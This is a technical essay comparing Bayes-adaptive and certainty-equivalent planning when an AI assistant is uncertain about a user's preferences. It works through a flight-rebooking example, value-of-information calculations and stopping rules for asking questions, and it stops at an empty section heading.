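# Acting, Asking or Deferring Under Uncertain Human Preferences: Bayes-Adaptive and Certainty-Equivalent Planning Compared

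## The decision problem and the two ways of planning

Planning under uncertain preferences is the problem of choosing actions on someone's behalf without knowing exactly what that person wants. AI assistants often face it because most instructions leave something open. In certainty-equivalent planning, the agent makes a best estimate of the person's wishes and plans as if that estimate were true. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) traces this idea to work by Simon in 1956. In Bayes-adaptive planning, the agent accounts for what it may learn later, so its plan already covers what to do if the person turns out to want something else. When does Bayes-adaptive planning lead an agent to hold back, ask or hand over a decision where certainty-equivalent planning would lead it to go ahead?

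The chance to learn before committing can make an agent cautious, but uncertainty about human preferences does not do so by itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The Off-Switch Game* that machines with a suitable degree of uncertainty about their objectives make for safer designs. They also pointed out that an agent with no way of learning more about its reward can ignore the uncertainty and behave as if the average were the truth. In some problems, the prospect of learning makes an agent bolder. The effect depends on what sources of information the agent has, what it must give up to use them, how reliable they are, whether anyone can undo the action afterwards, and whether the agent's model of people is right.

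### States, actions and a reward the agent does not know

The standard model of a decision that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A state *s* describes the situation the agent is in. An action *a* moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The agent receives a reward R(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent weights a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted total.

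In much of reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward signal after each action, so it can learn what an action is worth by trying it. A person's preferences are often harder to observe. In their 2012 workshop paper *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh drop the assumption that the environment reveals rewards. Their reward function represents a human operator's preferences, and the robot can reduce its uncertainty about them only by asking the operator questions.

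The unknown reward parameter θ determines how much the human values each outcome. If the agent knew θ, it would face an ordinary MDP with reward R_θ(*s*, *a*). The number of possible values of θ varies enormously between studies. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments used around ten or fewer, while its own environment has about 10^400. In both cases, the human's behaviour depends on θ, and the assistant has to choose without observing it.

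An example with two possible values of θ is enough to show how the planners differ. An assistant can move its user to an earlier flight. The change is worth +10 if the user wants it and −20 if not, and leaving the booking alone is worth 0. The assistant assigns probability 0.7 to the user wanting the change and 0.3 to the user not wanting it. This probability distribution over θ is the assistant's belief, which some authors call its knowledge state.

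A belief changes by Bayes' rule. If the agent observes *o*, the new belief in each value of θ is

b′(θ) = P(*o* | θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(*o* | θ′) · b(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the values θ′ that θ could take. In words, each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the observation. Suppose the assistant could send a short text message asking about the earlier flight. Of the users who want it, 90 per cent would answer yes; of those who do not, 30 per cent would also answer yes, because they are in a hurry and misread the question. A yes then raises the belief from 0.7 to 0.63/0.72, or 0.875. A no lowers it to 0.07/0.28, or 0.25.

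The assistant can do all of this arithmetic before it sends the message. It doesn't know which answer will come, but it knows that a yes has probability 0.72 and a no 0.28, and what it would believe after each. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.7, the assistant's current belief, because it can't expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call this kind of calculation "preposterior analysis". Bayes-adaptive planning depends on this analysis, which certainty-equivalent planning omits.

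### Acting, asking, waiting and deferring

Ordinary speech often blurs the differences between the assistant's options. Acting means changing the flight now, based on the assistant's current belief. Asking means getting an answer from the user and updating that belief, with the assistant still making the decision. Waiting means postponing the change until more information arrives, possibly without a question, such as when a dinner appears in the user's calendar for that evening. Deferring means proposing the change and letting the user approve or refuse it. Leaving the booking alone for good differs from waiting because it ends the decision problem with a value of 0.

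Asking is most easily confused with deferring, but the two can lead to different actions after the same answer. Suppose the assistant starts out more confident, with a belief of 0.95, and sends the same unreliable text message. If the user answers no, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to 0.095/0.130, or about 0.73. The change still has a positive average value at that belief, so an assistant that has only asked will go ahead despite the refusal. If it had deferred, it would have left the ticket unchanged. The two exchanges could look identical to the user until the ticket changes.

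Whether to ask and what to do before the answer arrives are also separate decisions, though the best choice for each depends on the other. In Cohn and colleagues' test problem, an agent assembles a machine from components whose types matter to the user, and it cannot change a component once it has fitted it. Answers to questions take two time steps to arrive. The agent can ask about one component and fit the others in the meantime, ask and do nothing until the reply arrives, or ask nothing and fit everything on its best guess.

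### Planning on an estimate

A certainty-equivalent planner works in a loop:

1. Estimate. Reduce the belief to a single reward function.
2. Plan. Compute the best policy for that reward function, as if it were true and would never be revised.
3. Act. Take the action which that policy prescribes now.
4. Re-estimate. Update the belief with whatever has come in, and return to the first step.

Some versions of certainty-equivalent planning first learn a model and afterwards only act on it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* objects that the division between these two phases is arbitrary and that the resulting policy can become outdated without anyone noticing. The continual version, which re-plans from the current model at every step, is the stronger alternative to Bayes-adaptive planning and the fairer one to compare it with.

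The first step also requires a choice of estimate. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, defines the certainty-equivalent solution as using a point estimate of the unknown parameter as if it were the true value. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the model under which the data are most probable. For preferences, the two natural choices are the single most likely value of θ and the reward averaged over the whole belief. A planner that uses the averaged reward is the mean-reward planner.

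In the flight example, the mean reward of acting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1. This is above 0, so the mean-reward planner changes the booking at once. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the change, the mean reward is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which reaches zero at *p* = 2/3, only just below 0.7. A planner that uses the most likely θ also acts, but it does so because it values the change at +10 and ignores the possible loss of 20. The two planners choose differently when *p* is between 1/2 and 2/3. At *p* = 0.6, for example, the mean reward is −2, so the mean-reward planner leaves the booking alone, while the most-likely-value planner still values the change at +10 and makes it. Some of the recklessness that people associate with acting on a best guess comes from using the most likely value instead of the mean. A mean-reward planner accounts for how bad a mistake would be, but not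 for the possibility of avoiding it by learning something first.

### Planning over future beliefs

A Bayes-adaptive planner treats its own belief as part of the situation. The state becomes a pair, the physical state together with the belief, and the policy assigns an action to every pair. In outline the planner proceeds as follows:

1. For each option open now, including asking and waiting, list the observations that could follow and the probability of each.
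2. For each observation, compute the belief that Bayes' rule would produce.
3. From each of those beliefs, find the best continuation by the same reasoning, on to the end of the problem.
4. Choose the option with the best average over all its branches. When a real observation arrives, move to the branch that matches it.

On each branch, the planner eventually stops gathering information and commits. Its stopping rule is the set of beliefs at which it does so. The procedure doesn't reward information for its own sake. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that affects future returns. For example, the flight assistant has no reason to find out which airline meal its user likes if both flights serve the same meal.

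Lidayan and colleagues give an example that can be checked by hand. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields 21 units of reward per meal. A nearby bush yields 150 per meal with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9, and each crossing between the plants subtracts 5 units. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. The mean-reward planner uses the bush's average reward of 15 per meal, which gives moving there and staying a value of 280. It therefore remains on the weed and never learns what the bush holds. The Bayes-adaptive planner chooses a plan worth 600: cross to the bush, take one bite, stay if there is food and return if there is none.

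The mean-reward planner misses it because its policies assign one action to each place. Under such a policy, the agent at the bush either always eats or always leaves, whatever the last bite revealed. "Stay if it was good" needs a policy that can depend on what the agent has learned. Here the prospect of learning makes the caterpillar more adventurous, but only because it cares enough about later meals. Lidayan and colleagues note that the Bayes-adaptive caterpillar also stays put if the discount factor is low enough; on their figures, the switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.815.

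The caterpillar learns by taking an exploratory bite, but an assistant that changes a flight to see whether the user minds has already made the change. To learn about preferences, an assistant usually asks a question or pauses instead.

### Learning without planning to learn

The certainty-equivalent agent can update its belief by Bayes' rule as exactly as the Bayes-adaptive agent does and change course on the next step, but it ignores this ability when it chooses an action. Suppose the certainty-equivalent caterpillar is on the bush and has not yet taken a bite. In practice it would stay if it found food and leave if it did not, so eating there is worth about 637. The caterpillar's own estimate is only about 389 (the paper gives 369, apparently an arithmetic error), because the plan it evaluates returns to the weed after the bite whether or not it finds food.

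Control engineers drew the same distinction half a century ago. Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, separated "feedback" controllers, which use past measurements, from "closed-loop" controllers, which also use what the designer knows about the measurements still to come. Neither kind sees the future. The second knows what instruments it will have and how noisy they are, and can choose its present action with that in mind. Tse put certainty equivalence in the feedback class and described learning there as "accidental". (Many engineers used the two terms interchangeably, as Tse complained.)

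Accidental learning can be enough, but it fails when the action that looks best on the current estimate produces no information. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated an example in which a controller had two periods to steer a system whose response to its control was uncertain. In one case, the average estimate of that response was zero. The certainty-equivalent controller therefore left its control at zero, which guaranteed that it would learn nothing about the response. Its average cost was 24.10. A controller that approximately planned for learning made a sizeable first move and reduced the average cost to 18.70. The best first move found in the simulations gave 17.60.

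In another case from the same study, certainty equivalence did better than the approximate closed-loop method, scoring 0.656 against 0.681 (lower is better). Bar-Shalom and Tse found no overall winner among the algorithms they compared. They studied uncertainty about how a system responds, not about what a person wants, but the lesson about approximation applies to both. An exact Bayes-adaptive planner does at least as well on average as any rival with the same information, provided its prior and model are right, but an approximate planner may do worse even then.

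Planners usually have to approximate the Bayes-adaptive solution. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of actions and observations, so *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) treats the exact solution as computationally intractable. Cohn and colleagues note that planning on the mean reward is no harder than solving one ordinary MDP, provided that the agent can compute the mean efficiently. This largely explains why certainty-equivalent methods are so common, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports that they are also usually quite competitive.

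Authors use "Bayes-optimal" for different planners. Cohn and colleagues apply it to the best policy under a belief that never changes, which is the mean-reward planner, while Lidayan and colleagues apply it to the agent that accounts for its own future learning when it plans.

If the flight assistant no longer has the text message, the calendar or any other way of hearing from the user before the booking closes, a Bayes-adaptive planner's belief stays at 0.7 in every future it considers. Changing the flight is then worth +1 on average in each of those futures, so an assistant that plans for learning rebooks as promptly as one that does not.

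## Why reward uncertainty alone changes nothing

The flight assistant's prompt rebooking illustrates a general result. If an agent's belief about the reward can never change, every policy has the same expected value under that belief as under the mean reward. A Bayes-adaptive planner and a mean-reward planner therefore rank all policies alike and, ties aside, choose the same one. This holds for long tasks as well as single decisions, however many values θ could take.

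### The proof

Suppose the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, and its observations carry no information about θ. Cohn and colleagues state the argument in one equation, which expands into five steps.

1. Fix a policy π. It can produce many histories *h*, each a sequence of states and actions. The probability of a history, P(*h* | π), depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so it is the same for every θ.
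2. For a known θ, the value of the policy is V_θ(π) = Σ_h P(*h* | π) Σ_t γ^t R_θ(s_t, a_t).
3. The agent does not know θ, so it averages over its belief: Σ_θ b(θ) V_θ(π).
4. Change the order of the sums, so that the averaging over θ happens inside each time step: Σ_h P(*h* | π) Σ_t γ^t Σ_θ b(θ) R_θ(s_t, a_t).
5. The innermost sum is the mean reward, R̄(s_t, a_t). The whole expression is therefore the value of π in an ordinary MDP whose reward is R̄.

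The equality holds for every policy, so whichever policy maximises one side also maximises the other.

Step 4 relies on linearity. The agent's objective is a weighted sum of rewards, so the average of a policy's values under several reward functions equals its value under their average. (With infinitely many time steps, this also requires bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1.) Steps 1 and 5 rely on the fixed belief. In step 1, it means that every θ shares the same histories, and in step 5, it means that R̄ is the same function throughout the task. Because its belief never changes, the Bayes-adaptive planner solves the same problem as the mean-reward planner.

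We can check the arithmetic by adding a second decision to the flight example. After changing the flight, the assistant can also move the hotel booking, which is worth +4 if the user wanted to arrive earlier and −6 if not. With a discount factor of 0.9, making both changes is worth 13.6 to a user who wanted to arrive earlier and −25.4 to one who did not. Weighting these values by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, gives an expected value of 1.9. The mean-reward planner averages the rewards for each change first. Each mean is +1, so the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 × 1, which is also 1.9.

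Now suppose the user reacts visibly to the new flight, so the assistant knows θ before it decides whether to move the hotel booking. The mean reward of moving the booking becomes +4 after a pleased reaction and −6 after an annoyed one. A policy that moves it only after a pleased reaction has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 4 = 3.52. No single reward function R̄ describes both cases, and the proof fails at step 1 because a history that contains an annoyed reaction is more probable under one θ than under the other. Cohn and colleagues describe their own problem this way, with a mean reward that changes as the robot learns from the operator's answers.

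Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same equivalence with matrices. They infer a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour, and the learner must then choose a policy. For a fixed policy, the values of all states form a vector V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T holds the transition probabilities under that policy and R the rewards. Since (I − γT)⁻¹ does not depend on the rewards, the mean of V equals the value computed from the mean of R. They also show that the best policy for the mean reward minimises the expected shortfall against an agent that knew the true reward.

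### Why a wider belief has no effect

R̄ does not depend on the spread of the belief. Suppose one assistant is certain that the new flight is worth +1. A second has the original belief, +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. A third thinks the change is equally likely to be worth +1,002 or −1,000. All three beliefs have a mean of +1, so all three assistants change the flight at once. If an agent has no way to learn, making it less sure of what people want without changing the mean does not slow it down.

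Consulting a human does not help either, unless the human's response depends on θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who approves each proposal at random with a fixed probability *p*. Deferring is then worth *p* times the action's mean value, which never exceeds the value of the better of acting and doing nothing. If the flight assistant's user approved half of all proposals without reading them, deferring would be worth 0.5 and acting 1.

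### Simon, Theil and the paint factory

The term "certainty equivalence" comes from a related theorem about uncertain demand rather than uncertain reward. In the early 1950s the US Office of Naval Research paid a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, including the economist Herbert Simon, to study industrial planning. The team chose a paint factory near Pittsburgh. Klein recounts in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that the factory regularly made about 1,500 items, and its managers had to set production, stock and staffing without knowing future sales. The data and desk calculators of the time were not enough to work with the full probability distribution of demand.

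The team got around the difficulty by approximating costs with a quadratic function. A one-period example shows why this helps. If a factory makes *x* tins, demand is D, and the cost is (*x* − D)², then the expected cost is (*x* − E[D])² + Var(D). The choice of *x* doesn't affect the variance, so the factory should plan for average demand. If demand is equally likely to be 100 or 200, it should make 150. But if each missing tin costs 3 and each surplus tin costs 1, making 150 has an expected cost of 100 and making 200 has an expected cost of only 50, so the factory should not plan for the average.

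Simon proved the many-period version in 1956. To find the optimal first-period action, the planner can replace uncertain future values with their unconditional expectations. Theil, who had published a similar result in 1954, likewise limited it to the first period in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957), where later actions use the information available by then. Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004) sets out the strict assumptions behind the version that economists now use: a quadratic objective, linear equations of motion, Gaussian shocks with mean zero, and a planner who knows the model apart from those shocks. External variables, such as demand, must also evolve independently of the planner's actions.

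The team calculated that the rule it derived from this approximation would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5 per cent a year, and the monthly update took five minutes. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) claimed only that the decisions are optimal for the simplified quadratic world and, at best, satisfactory for the real one.

The mean-reward result holds for any MDP with known transitions, provided the agent's belief never changes. Simon and Theil's planner does learn, revising its forecasts each month as new sales figures arrive. Yet its first action is the one it would take if the forecasts were certain, because its decisions do not affect what it learns about demand and, with quadratic costs and linear dynamics, its best action depends only on the average forecast. So even an agent that knows it will learn more may have no reason to hold back.

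Noise in the linear-quadratic problem makes the planner worse off. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, raises the standard deviation of the shocks in a small example from 0 to 3. The expected loss grows with the variance, but the best correction stays at about 0.52 units per unit of deviation. Widening a belief over rewards while keeping its mean the same changes neither the best action nor the expected value.

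### Other estimates and other unknowns

The equivalence holds for a planner that uses the mean reward, but not for one that uses the most likely θ, and the gap between the two can be far larger than in the flight example. If an action is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −1,000 with probability 0.05, its mean is about −49, but the planner that uses the most likely θ still takes it. That planner can also be too cautious, passing up an action worth +1,000 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6.

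Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean reward to the most likely one, partly because beliefs about rewards often have several peaks and the highest may represent the rest poorly. On simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method, which averages over the belief, produced substantially better policies than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the earlier algorithm is equivalent to picking the most likely reward under a particular prior when the expert is perfect and fully observed. But the simulated experts were imperfect and the two methods assumed different priors, so the choice of estimate accounts for only part of the improvement.

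Averaging θ is also different from averaging the reward. Suppose θ is the time at which the user wants to land, equally likely to be 2 p.m. or 6 p.m., and the reward is 10 for a flight that lands within an hour of that time and 0 otherwise. The mean of θ is 4 p.m. A planner that plugs in this mean books the 4 p.m. flight, which is too far from either time. The mean-reward planner calculates an expected reward of 5 for the 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. flights and 0 for the 4 p.m. flight. If the reward were −(landing time − θ)², plugging in the mean of θ would give the right flight, by the same algebra as in the paint example.

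The answer can even depend on how the designer expresses the unknown. *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (van de Water and Willems, 1981) takes a quantity *a* and defines *b* as its square root. If *b* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the mean of *a* is 5, but the square of the mean of *b* is 4. An engineer who plugs in the mean of *a* therefore gets a different model of the same system from one who plugs in the mean of *b*. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example in which the unknown is nearly always −1 and very occasionally a large positive number, so that its mean is 0, a value it almost never takes. Planning on that mean leads to a loss nearly three times that of the best decision.

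The proof does not extend to uncertain transition probabilities, because V = (I − γT)⁻¹R is linear in R but not in T. Consider a machine that pays 1 per step and keeps running after each step with probability *q*, where *q* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the machine is worth 20 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second, or 10.95 on average. Its value calculated from the average *q* of 0.75 is only about 3.5. An agent that planned with average probabilities would therefore wrongly choose a certain payment of 5 over the machine. The agent chooses only once, at the start, so the difference does not come from later learning.

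*The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, explains that with a quadratic objective and a known linear economy, uncertainty about future shocks leaves the interest-rate decision unchanged. The decision can change when the effect of the policy itself is uncertain. Suppose a central bank wants to move inflation by one point, and each unit of its instrument moves it by one point on average, with a variance of 0.25. If the bank uses *u* units, the expected squared miss is (*u* − 1)² + 0.25*u*², which is smallest at *u* = 0.8, a fifth less than the bank's best estimate suggests. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) credits Brainard with formalising this in 1967 and quotes the economist Alan Blinder's version, which is to work out the response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". The bank should do less even if it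 has no prospect of learning. However, uncertainty about how strongly a disturbance persists can call for a more vigorous response.

### Caution from risk aversion

A designer can also make an agent cautious by changing its objective. Hansen and Sargent give a risk-sensitive formula that replaces the expected value of an uncertain payoff U with (2/σ) log E[exp(σU/2)], where σ is zero or negative. At zero the formula reduces to the expected value, and as σ falls, bad outcomes count for more. They also analyse a planner that considers a set of possible models without assigning them probabilities and plans for the worst case. The table shows the value that each of four rules assigns to changing the flight when the assistant can learn nothing more. Leaving the booking alone is worth 0.

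| Rule | 60% sure the user wants the change | 70% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | −2, leave | +1, change | +9.7, change |
| Most likely θ | +10, change | +10, change | +10, change |
| Risk-sensitive, σ = −0.2 | −11.6, leave | −9.1, leave | +8.3, change |
| Worst case | −20, leave | −20, leave | −20, leave |

The risk-sensitive assistant needs to be about 91 per cent sure before it acts, compared with 67 per cent for the mean-reward planner. The worst-case assistant never acts while a reward of −20 remains possible. The spread of the belief affects both assistants' decisions because neither objective is linear in the reward, so step 4 of the proof does not hold.

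One objection is that this caution counts the user's dislike of gambles twice. If the user dislikes gambles, R_θ should already reflect that, so maximising its mean is correct. This objection is strong where R_θ measures how much each outcome matters to the user. It is weaker where the designer suspects that the list of possible θ is wrong. Worst-case planning addresses that kind of doubt, which also leads some designers of trained systems to score outputs pessimistically.

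Neither rule gives the assistant a reason to consult anyone. Hansen and Sargent show that, in the linear-quadratic setting, planning for the worst case keeps the optimisation step of Simon and Theil's method and only makes the forecasts more pessimistic. An agent can therefore be very cautious and still plan on a single forecast, without considering what it might learn.

Risk aversion also favours the safest option, which may not be the one that leaves the human in charge. In a reversed version of the flight example, the user's present booking is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, while the new flight is certain to be worth 0. The mean-reward planner leaves the booking alone. The risk-sensitive assistant values the present booking at −9.1 and changes it immediately, without asking the user. An assistant that expects to learn holds back because the user's answer could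 change what it does. It loses that reason if it can no longer get an answer, whereas the risk-averse assistant remains cautious.

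## How a Bayes-adaptive planner decides when to stop asking

If the flight assistant can reach its user before the booking closes, the two planners no longer behave the same way. Suppose each question reduces the reward by *c* for the interruption, and the user answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the earlier flight suits them. Replies arrive without delay, and errors in them are independent. The mean-reward planner still changes the booking immediately. The Bayes-adaptive planner may ask first, and after every reply it has to decide whether to ask again.

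### The equation

The planner makes this decision with the Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving MDPs. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states it leads to. A Bayes-adaptive planner applies the same rule to pairs of world state *s* and belief *b*:

V(*s*, *b*) = max_a [ R̄_b(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′, *o* | *s*, *b*, *a*) V(*s*′, *b*′) ]

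As before, R̄ is the mean reward, *o* an observation and *b*′ the updated belief. The sum runs over all pairs of next state and observation. Replacing *b*′ with *b* on the right-hand side gives the mean-reward planner.

Asking earns −*c* and leaves the booking as it was, so its value is

Q(*s*, *b*, ask) = −*c* + γ [ P(yes | *b*) V(*s*, *b*_yes) + P(no | *b*) V(*s*, *b*_no) ].

A mean-reward planner uses *b* in place of both *b*_yes and *b*_no. Asking is then worth at most the value the assistant already expects minus *c*, so this planner never asks for any positive *c*.

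J. J. Martin set out this way of planning in a 1967 book on Bayesian decision problems and Markov chains. In *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) developed procedures for computing solutions. Godara, Aléman and Yu (2024) point out in *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* that the agent no longer has to know how its environment works, but it must know how its own beliefs will change. An assistant therefore needs a model of how people answer questions.

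### Why an answer is worth paying for

A yes has probability 0.62 and raises the assistant's belief from 0.7 to 0.903. A no has probability 0.38 and lowers it to 0.368. The probability-weighted average of the two new beliefs must be 0.7. An answer can be worth something even though it leaves the belief unchanged on average.

The shape of the value function explains this. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the change, changing the booking is worth 30*p* − 20 and leaving it alone is worth 0. The value of the better action is the higher of these two straight lines, so its graph is flat up to *p* = 2/3 and rises from there. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, meaning that a line drawn between two points on the graph never passes below it. Here the graph has a height of 0 at *p* = 0.368 and 7.10 at *p* = 0.903. Weighted by their probabilities, these heights average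 4.4, whereas the height at *p* = 0.7 is 1.

One question therefore raises the expected value from 1 to 4.4. The difference of 3.4 is the value of information, and the assistant should not ask if the penalty for asking is larger than that. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) uses this definition in general form, comparing a decision-maker who receives the information with one who holds the average belief. Some papers, including *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), subtract the penalty first. That paper notes that the result cannot be positive if an answer doesn't change the belief, what the agent may do, or what its later actions are worth.

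Another calculation gives the same 3.4 and shows which answer produces it. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, compare the agent's old plan with its new plan, evaluating both under the belief it holds after the answer. After a yes, the flight assistant's plan doesn't change, so the gain is zero. After a no, its old plan of changing the booking would be worth −8.95 and its new plan of leaving it alone is worth 0, so the gain is 8.95. The probability of a no is 0.38, which makes the average gain 0.38 × 8.95, or 3.4. All of the question's value therefore comes from the chance that the user will say no and stop the assistant from changing the booking.

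Evaluating both plans under the new belief matters because a useful answer can still lower the assistant's expected reward. A "no" lowers it from 1 to 0, so comparing expected reward before and after the answer would make the answer look like a loss.

I. J. Good published the general result in 1967, although Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it decades earlier. Good's theorem states that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. The proof is short:

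1. Let *a** be the best action on the current belief. Its expected utility is Σ_θ b(θ) U(*a**, θ).
2. Suppose the agent makes the observation and takes *a** whatever it sees. Its expected utility is exactly the same, because the possible new beliefs average to the current one.
3. Suppose instead that it takes the best action after each observation. On every branch, this is at least as good as *a**, so the average is at least as high. It is strictly higher if some possible observation would make another action better than *a**.

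Step 3 depends on the agent being free to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives this freedom as the classical reason why information cannot have negative value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the formal conditions: the agent's choices do not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its later choices are consistent with its present plans, and its prior is a proper probability distribution. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without restrictions. The conditions are less likely to hold when the information comes from a person who reacts to the assistant.

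The theorem is also about averages, calculated with the agent's own probabilities, so an individual answer can still make the outcome worse. In 14 per cent of cases, the user wants the earlier flight but answers no by mistake, and an assistant that asks once and follows the answer misses a change worth 10. Asking is still worthwhile because it prevents four-fifths of the unwanted changes, each worth −20.

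### Act, ask or refrain

For a single question, two thresholds on the assistant's prior belief *p* determine the value of information. The assistant changes the booking after a yes if *p* was above 1/3, and even after a no if *p* was above 8/9. Below 1/3 or above 8/9, it would do the same thing whatever the user said, so the question is worth nothing. The question is worth 12*p* − 4 when *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 16 − 18*p* when *p* is between 2/3 and 8/9.

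An assistant that can ask only once should therefore ask when *p* is between (4 + *c*)/12 and (16 − *c*)/18, or between 0.375 and 0.861 if *c* is 0.5. It leaves the booking alone when *p* is below this range and changes it when *p* is above. The range narrows from both sides as *c* rises, and closes when *c* reaches 4. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) gives the same kind of rule in terms of losses. The agent compares its expected loss from acting now with its average expected loss after one observation, plus a penalty for making that observation.

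A question is most valuable at *p* = 2/3, where the assistant is indifferent between changing the booking and leaving it alone. The assistant is most uncertain about the user at *p* = 1/2, so the answer would be more informative there, but it would be worth only 2 instead of 4 because the assistant already leans towards leaving the ticket alone. Some systems choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that this can give a high score to questions irrelevant to the task. They instead choose questions by value of information in a language-model assistant, as does *Value of Information* (2026).

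### Looking further than one question

Suppose the assistant asks and the user says yes. The belief is now 0.903 and changing the booking is worth 7.10. A second yes would raise the belief to 0.974, and a no would return it to 0.7. The assistant would change the booking at either belief, so asking again is worth nothing, even though it would reduce the assistant's uncertainty by about 0.1 bits.

But the assistant may be able to ask up to two more questions. A no to the first brings it back to 0.7, where a further question is worth 3.4. That no has probability 0.258, so being able to ask the second question is worth 0.258 × 3.4 = 0.877 before costs. The assistant asks the first question for certain and the second with probability 0.258, which is 1.258 questions on average. It should therefore continue if 0.877 exceeds 1.258*c*, or if *c* is below about 0.70. With no limit on the number of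 questions, the threshold rises to about 0.77, because the assistant could also continue after a second no.

After an initial no, the belief is 0.368 and the assistant would leave the booking unchanged. Another question has a 42 per cent chance of producing a yes, which would return the belief to 0.7 and make the change worth 1. If the assistant must decide immediately afterwards, the question is therefore worth 0.42. If it can ask another question after a yes, the expected value following that yes rises from 1 to 4.4, before subtracting any penalty for asking. The plan is then worth 0.421 × 4.4 = 1.85 before penalties and uses 1.42 questions on average. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if the penalty per question is below about 1.30, more than three times the limit of 0.42 when only one question is considered.

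This makes the full planner ask over a much wider range of beliefs than a planner that looks only one question ahead. At a cost of 0.5 and with no limit on questions, the full planner asks at any belief between about 0.14 and 0.94, while the one-question planner asks between 0.375 and 0.861. The full planner's range is wider here because it accounts for how a first answer can make a second more useful.

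The statistician Abraham Wald developed a stopping rule of this form in the 1940s for choosing between two hypotheses while data are still coming in. His sequential probability ratio test tracks how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when the ratio passes an upper or lower limit. In the flight example, each yes multiplies the ratio by 4 and each no divides it by 4, so only the difference between the numbers of yeses and noes matters. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, the assistant that starts from 0.7 should change the booking once yeses lead by two, and leave it alone once noes lead by two. Wald's limits depend on how often the tester can tolerate each kind of error, whereas a Bayes-adaptive planner derives its limits from its prior, the harm each mistake would do to the user, and the penalty for another question.

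These figures depend on the user's errors being independent. If the user misreads the same message the same way every time, a second reply adds no information, and the best plan is to ask once. An assistant that wrongly treated the replies as independent would grow more confident with each repetition of the same mistake.

### Four planners compared

The table compares four planners that start from a belief of 0.7 and incur a penalty of 0.5 per question. The full Bayes-adaptive planner has no limit on questions. The one-step planner asks only when the value of the next question alone exceeds the penalty, and it repeats that calculation after each answer. The sampling planner randomly draws one hypothesis about the user according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

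| Planner | What it does | Average number of questions | Chance of an unwanted change | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reward | Changes the booking at once | 0 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Sampling | Changes it with probability 0.7, otherwise leaves it | 0 | 21% | 0.70 |
| One-step | Asks once and follows the answer | 1 | 6% | 3.90 |
| Full Bayes-adaptive | Asks until yeses or noes lead by two | 2.94 | 1.8% | 4.76 |

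Most of the improvement comes from considering a question at all. The one-step planner gains 2.90 over the mean-reward planner, and planning further ahead adds another 0.86. The second gain disappears when the price of a question is above 1.30. Between 1.30 and 3.4, the full planner asks exactly once and follows the answer, as the one-step planner does. Above 3.4, it changes the booking without asking, as the mean-reward planner does.

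Sampling does worst here, although it is a sound method elsewhere. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes a version called Bayesian DP, which draws one model at every step and takes the best action for that model. *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) reports that this converges to the best policy in MDPs if the agent redraws often enough. It works there because the agent sees the effects of the different actions it takes. The flight assistant learns by asking questions, but every hypothesis it could draw already includes the user's answers, so asking about the user's wishes always looks wasteful.

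### Planning with less computation

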